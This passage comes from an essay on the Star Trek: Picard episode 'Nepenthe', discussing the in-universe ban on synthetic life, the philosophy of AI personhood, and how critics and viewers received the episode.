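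The evidence for even a one-in-a-million chance is also poor. None of the shots that Hillebrand and Schneider list shows a synth doing anything. Jurati sees a catastrophe and the despair of people who have seen it before her, but she has to take Oh's word for what caused it. DeCandido complained that even after this scene he didn't know what information could lead a moral scientist to kill someone she loved. Oh does seem sincere, since Metawitches notes that she screams in anguish when the meld ends.

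Handlen wishes Narissa had been a decent person fighting what she believed was a terrible evil. He is right that her sneering makes the ban too easy to dismiss. Jurati is closer to what he wanted, because she is kind, frightened and sick with guilt, and she believed Oh enough to kill for her. By the end of the episode she would rather poison herself than lead Narek to Soji, though she never says whether she has stopped believing in the vision or just can't bear to act on it again.

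### What the rest of the season reveals

The next episode, "Broken Pieces", shows where the vision came from. Years earlier, Oh and other members of the Zhat Vash touched an ancient relic that gave them the vision, and many went mad. The A.V. Club recounts that Narissa wept, then asked Oh where they should begin, and Oh replied, "Mars." The Daily Dot observes that the Zhat Vash spread their own hatred to others by letting androids take the blame for the attack there.

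The main argument for the ban fails because the androids on Mars were sabotaged and hadn't turned on anyone by themselves. A smaller argument remains, which is that even an innocent workforce is dangerous if a saboteur can turn all of it into weapons at once. But improving security and checking who was in charge of it at Starfleet would be more obvious responses than a ban.

The vision turns out to be partly true. Before the finale, Jammer's Reviews took it to be one narrow group's interpretation and expected it to prove wrong. In the two-part finale, Sutra, an android who looks like Soji, sees the vision through a mind meld with Jurati and concludes that it was a message for synths. Powerful synthetic beings will destroy organic life if they are called. A Romulan fleet is on its way to kill everyone on Coppelius, so the synths build a beacon to call these beings, and Soji switches it on.

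Picard flies out to face the Romulan fleet. According to TV Tropes, his willingness to die for the synths persuades Soji to turn the beacon off. Starfleet ships commanded by Riker arrive in time to protect the planet. Riker had told Picard on the dock that he would need a very good reason to return to active duty. The Romulans withdraw, and the Federation makes Coppelius a protectorate and lifts the ban.

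The Zhat Vash could fairly call this a near miss. The beings they feared were real, synths did summon them, and everyone survived because Soji changed her mind. But the synths only called for help because the Zhat Vash were coming to exterminate them. The ban had also made matters worse by driving Maddox's work into secrecy. Soong blames it for making Maddox deceptive, according to Women at Warp, and that deception led to Soji being on the cube with Narek. The finale makes a strong case for treating existing synths well, but a weaker one for creating more while the beings who might answer a beacon still exist.

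### Two different complaints about the ban

Thad's death supports the complaint that the ban deprives people of useful technology, but not the complaint that it wrongs synthetic beings. If the Federation had allowed positronic matrices only in hospitals, Thad might have lived, but making Soji would still have been a crime. He might also have lived if the Federation had let anyone build and own androids, but in a society that kept thousands of androids like Data as property, which is what Picard warned the court about in "The Measure of a Man".

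The cure also raises a possible ethical problem. Green says it had to be cultured in "a synth's positronic matrix", and if that means the working brain of an android like Data, the treatment uses part of a person. Data would surely have volunteered, but another android might not, and Troi doesn't mention what the android would want. This worry disappears if the matrix could be a piece of laboratory equipment, but Troi doesn't say which it was.

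Soji is better evidence that the ban wrongs synths. Metawitches guesses that if Starfleet caught her, it would at best put her in a drawer beside B-4, Data's dismantled predecessor, and at worst destroy her on sight. Either would wrong someone who already exists. It's less clear that preventing new androids wrongs anyone, since someone who is never made can't be deprived of anything. So this complaint bears more on how to treat Soji than on whether to build more androids.

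Concern for synths can be a reason not to make them. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) considers beings who might be persons or might fall far short of it, when nobody can tell which. If we deny them full rights, we may enslave and kill people, but if we grant those rights, we may sacrifice people for machines, for example by saving six robots from a fire instead of five humans. Schwitzgebel argues that deleting a being with a 15% chance of being a person is morally like exposing a human to a 15% risk of death. He proposes that we avoid creating such beings while their status is unclear, though he admits that this could block valuable advances. Thad's cure might have been one of them. This is a better reason for restraint than the Zhat Vash had, because it doesn't depend on the attack on Mars or the vision, and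 it gives nobody an excuse to hurt Soji. But Soji already exists, so the Federation would still have to decide which mistake to risk with her.

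## How critics and viewers received the episode

Many critics who followed the season weekly in early 2020 thought "Nepenthe" was the best episode so far. The A.V. Club put that in its headline, and Handlen gave the episode an A-. Jammer's Reviews called it "perhaps the best Picard outing yet". Henry Werhane of The Escapist thought it the strongest yet, even with its "huge flaws". Christian Blauvelt gave it an A at IndieWire, TechRadar's *Star Trek: Picard episode 7 recap* gave it four stars, and CoramDeo of Doux Reviews gave it "5 out of 6 wood-stove pizzas". Richard Edwards of GamesRadar+ found it as brilliant as the much busier episode before it.

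Rotten Tomatoes, which scores episodes by the percentage of reviews that are favourable, gives "Nepenthe" 100% from 17 reviews. The season as a whole has 86%, and the finale only 56%, according to Looper's *The Worst Episode In Star Trek*. The score does not measure how much critics liked the episode. One of the 17 reviews, Hayden Cornmell's *Old Friends Return* for Film Inquiry, calls it the most enjoyable episode yet and also a reminder of why the series was so frustrating. Outright pans were rare, but the blog The Stop Button compared watching the series to "drowning in stupid".

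### What critics liked

Most of the praise went to the reunion. DeCandido felt the same glee he felt in 1979, when the original cast came back in *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* after ten years of reruns, "even though the movie was terrible". Handlen teared up when Riker hugged Picard. He thought two-thirds of the episode was wonderful, and that Frakes and Stewart just spending time together had more life than almost anything else in the series.

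Edwards thought the scenes work because Picard is no longer the couple's commanding officer, so viewers see the three of them as equals for the first time, and Troi can scold him as she never could on the Enterprise. Edwards was baffled that the credits name Frakes as a special guest star but not Sirtis, given how much Troi matters to the story.

Several reviewers thought the episode made the best use yet of Troi. Jammer wrote that he didn't often agree with her speeches about empathy, and that *The Next Generation* should have written her the way she is here, when she explains Soji's fear to Picard. The Spool's *Star Trek Picard episode 7 Nepenthe recap* called Sirtis's performance her best in Star Trek. One A.V. Club reader joked that in the old series an alien would yell and Troi would report sensing anger, and pointed out that here she diagnoses Soji using only her training.

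Some fans considered it a mistake that Troi cannot sense Soji's feelings. The novelist Christopher L. Bennett pointed out in a comment at Reactor that Troi had sensed Data's emotions in "Descent", and another reader added that she had sensed those of Lal, the daughter Data built. TV Obsessive suggested that Data's emotion chip might work differently from Soji's emotions. Even if it is an error, it helped the episode, because Troi has to listen to Soji as anyone else would.

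Kestra was the other favourite. Critics don't usually like children in Star Trek, and Gavia Baker-Whitelaw of The Daily Dot said only that Kestra was less annoying than Wesley Crusher, the boy genius of *The Next Generation*. But Lulu Wilson's performance made Kestra DeCandido's favourite Star Trek character, ahead of Worf and Kira, and he demanded a spin-off about the wild girls of the woods. A viewer commenting at Jammer's Reviews had the same idea. TV Obsessive called for Kestra to be a lead in the planned Starfleet Academy series.

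### Did the episode stop the plot for nostalgia?

Most reviewers liked the slow pace. Edwards called it a brave choice so late in the season, and TechRadar almost wished the whole series were this slow. Jammer had often asked in earlier reviews whether an episode moved the plot forward, but this one convinced him that it hardly needs to if the writers "allow the characters to breathe". His best example is Troi bracing herself before she opens Thad's door, from which viewers learn most of what they need to know before anyone explains it.

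Mark Laherty disagreed in a review of the whole season for Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine. He doesn't name "Nepenthe", but he clearly means it when he complains of "the entire episode in which the plot is put on pause" so that Picard can spend time with Riker. To Laherty, this was the worst case of a wider problem. Earlier Star Trek series rarely expected viewers to know the previous ones, because network shows needed to attract new viewers. Streaming removed that pressure, and he found the resulting references to old episodes "uniformly insufferable". He liked the patient opening episodes, so he was objecting to how the writers used the time rather than to the slow pace.

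The plot still advances a little. By the end of the episode, Soji has agreed to travel with Picard, they know where her planet is, and Jurati has disabled the tracker. Erik Kain of Forbes, quoted by Rotten Tomatoes, also thought the visit filled a gap in the story by showing why Picard hadn't just called his old crew. But the episode could have covered all this much faster, so Laherty is right that much of it is there to let viewers spend time with the characters.

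Whether that shuts out newcomers depends on the scene. Riker's hug and his talk with Picard on the dock rely on decades of shared history. DeCandido admits that the reunion is more poignant for people who watched that history develop over seven years of television and four films, and tells everyone else to watch *The Next Generation*, which is just what Laherty was complaining about. But Kestra and Thad are new characters, and viewers don't need to have seen an old episode to understand a frightened young woman who doesn't trust her hosts. Troi even explains how the dinner imitates Picard's staff meetings. The episode gives newcomers more than Laherty allows, though they will probably wonder why everyone is so moved by Riker.

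Handlen had admired the decision to keep the old cast away, but seeing Frakes and Sirtis made him wonder if that decision had been a mistake, because next to them Picard's new crew looked like "thinly sketched ideas". He would have spent the entire hour with the Riker and Troi household. Many of his readers objected that nobody had promised them a visit with old friends. One argued that the comparison was unfair, since viewers barely knew the crew of *The Next Generation* after seven episodes either. That is a fair defence, although *Picard*'s first season had only ten episodes to make people care about the new characters.

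### Hugh, Narissa and the scenes away from the planet

Hugh's death drew the most criticism. Handlen called it a waste of a character with a rich past, Jammer "dumb and shortsighted", TechRadar "contrived and unnecessary", and Baker-Whitelaw "needlessly grim". Some of this criticism came from affection for Hugh, as Baker-Whitelaw admitted. Hugh's death also followed those of Maddox and Icheb, a former Borg from *Star Trek: Voyager*, whom the writers had killed only two episodes earlier.

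Jammer thought Narissa's respect for the treaty was a way of stalling, since she soon finds an excuse to ignore it, and he wondered what evidence she had that Hugh had broken any rules. DeCandido thought a scene was missing, because Elnor was defending Hugh at the end of the previous episode but is absent without explanation when Narissa lines up her prisoners. The Spool regretted what Hugh's death cut short, including his grief for the people Narissa had shot and his growing closeness to Elnor. Cornmell thought the contrast between the handling of Hugh's death and the careful treatment of Thad's made the two halves of the episode seem "at war with each other".

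Not everyone objected to Hugh's death. Edwards found it "remarkably heartbreaking" for a character who had appeared in so few episodes. TV Obsessive called it more meaningful than Icheb's because Hugh died planning to take the cube from the Romulans, and others might carry out the plan. Chabon defended the death on similar grounds. In the next episode Seven of Nine takes control of the cube and the Romulans abandon it, but before leaving, the Romulans kill the Borg drones still in stasis aboard by releasing them into space. Hugh's plan therefore half succeeds, since the drones were among the people he wanted to save. Chabon's defence explains why Hugh would risk his life, but the critics were mostly asking why the story needed him to die. It seems to have needed his death to give Elnor a reason to call Seven.

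Narissa had few admirers. Handlen described her as "what if lady but villain". Chris Bryant, in VODzilla's *Amazon UK TV review* (2020), also found her generic, and scored the episode 10 for "Feels" but only 6 for "Battles". Some viewers at Jammer's Reviews liked her more. One enjoyed the over-the-top performance, and another thought her cold-blooded shooting of the former Borg had finally turned her from a caricature into a real threat.

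Reviewers were more divided over the La Sirena storyline. Jammer liked the suspense and thought Alison Pill conveyed Jurati's distress exceptionally well. Werhane thought it was lazy to have something interrupt Jurati every time she is about to confess to Rios. The flashback to Commodore Oh's mind meld also annoyed several reviewers. The Spool called the meld a shortcut that turned a timid scientist into a murderer too quickly, while Edwards praised the timing of the series' revelations.

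The best case against the flashback came from Mal, a viewer who gave the episode two and a half stars out of four at Jammer's Reviews. The meeting with Oh takes place around the time of the second episode. If the writers had shown all of it then, viewers would have spent the following weeks watching Jurati struggle with what she knew, including her decision to kill Maddox. Mal's model was Baltar in *Battlestar Galactica*, whose guilty knowledge the audience shares. Saving the vision for the seventh episode created a surprise, but Werhane thought it added little except the tracker. Mal's version would have made Jurati a better character, and might also have given viewers a reason to take the fear of synthetics seriously before they saw the damage the ban had done.

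### How much of the response was about Soji

Most reviewers wrote much less about Soji than about the reunion. Handlen describes her state of mind in one long sentence and never mentions that she is an android. TechRadar describes her distrust in its plot summary, but its verdict covers Riker, Troi, Hugh, Narissa and Elnor, but not her. DeCandido says she doesn't get lost in the nostalgia, but his two short paragraphs about her contain fewer words than his praise for Kestra. Jammer praises Isa Briones in a sentence and otherwise discusses Soji mainly as the subject of Troi's speech.

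A few critics wrote about the visit from Soji's point of view. Gizmodo Australia's main review devotes its last five paragraphs to her reasons for doubting Picard and to Kestra's patience with her. Edwards observes that viewers assume Picard is the good guy because they have always known him as the hero, but for Soji "it's a fine line between rescue and abduction". Baker-Whitelaw notices that when she introduces herself as "just Soji", she drops the surname of a family that never existed. Some viewers also took her side, including a Doux Reviews reader who wrote, "Give her a damn minute, Picard!"

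All of these writers treat Soji as a person without asking whether she is one. The Spool introduces her as more or less a teenager whose boyfriend tried to kill her an hour before she found out she was an android, and counts the discovery among several good reasons for her not to trust anyone. Star Trek critics probably considered the question settled after Data's hearing and six episodes with Soji. But it was still open for Soji, and reviewers who skipped it missed part of what was upsetting her.

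Werhane comes closest to focusing on Soji's discovery that she is an android. He treats Troi's line "Real isn't always better" as the episode's thesis and connects it to how its retired officers live. Picard has moved to a vineyard, Raffi tends potted plants, and Riker and Troi grow their own food, all preferring natural things to replicated ones. Soji is sitting among people who love natural things just after learning that she is artificial. Mal instead treats Soji's line from the same conversation, "Real is so much better", as the episode's emotional message. Werhane's reading is better, since Troi's reply is meant to correct Soji.

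The Spool and Cornmell also connect Thad's death to Soji's worth. The Spool takes Troi to mean that someone like Soji might have saved her son, and calls this the strongest affirmation a parent could offer. Cornmell sees Soji as a hope that such deaths won't happen again. Both mean this warmly, but they value Soji for being useful, which doesn't answer her fear that she is a thing.

Reviewers expressed plenty of sympathy for Soji but argued very little about synthetic persons. They gave the ban even less attention. Baker-Whitelaw called it "paranoid bigotry" in passing, and most others mentioned it only to explain the disease, which they often criticized as contrived. Rebecca Rosen's essay discusses personhood, but it is about the season as a whole. Weekly reviewers had a day or two to write and three storylines to cover, so they were likely to focus first on the reunion that fans had awaited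 for eighteen years.

### Later reputation

"Nepenthe" still has a good reputation, though it no longer stands out as it did in March 2020. ComicBook.com's *The 7 Best Episodes of Star Trek* ranks it seventh across all three seasons of *Picard*. *Star Trek Picard (PIC)*, a guide to the series on the fan site Ex Astris Scientia, leaves it out of its top five and ranks "Surrender" first. In that third-season episode, Riker and Troi argue about their grief for Thad. Looking back from that episode, DeCandido wrote in *Consequences that Haven't Happened Yet* that the couple in "Nepenthe" had seemed "if not fine—at least in decent shape".

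By then the series had given Handlen what he asked for. In SlashFilm's *Star Trek: Picard's 11 Most Nostalgic Moments* (2023), Margaret David recounts that Stewart had wanted new stories, but Terry Matalas, who ran the third season, persuaded him that nostalgia isn't always bad. That season reunited almost the whole bridge crew of the Enterprise, and David calls its story arguably the best of the series. The season's popularity suggests that Laherty was in the minority, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about newcomers, since the people most likely to still be watching were fans of the old show.

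The episode won no major awards. The season's Emmy nominations for individual episodes went to "Stardust City Rag", "Absolute Candor" and the finale, and "Absolute Candor" won for its prosthetic make-up. At the Saturn Awards, which honour science fiction, fantasy and horror, Stewart won best television actor for the series and Briones was nominated as a younger performer. The series' nominee for best guest star was Jeri Ryan, who plays Seven of Nine, rather than Frakes, Sirtis or Wilson.
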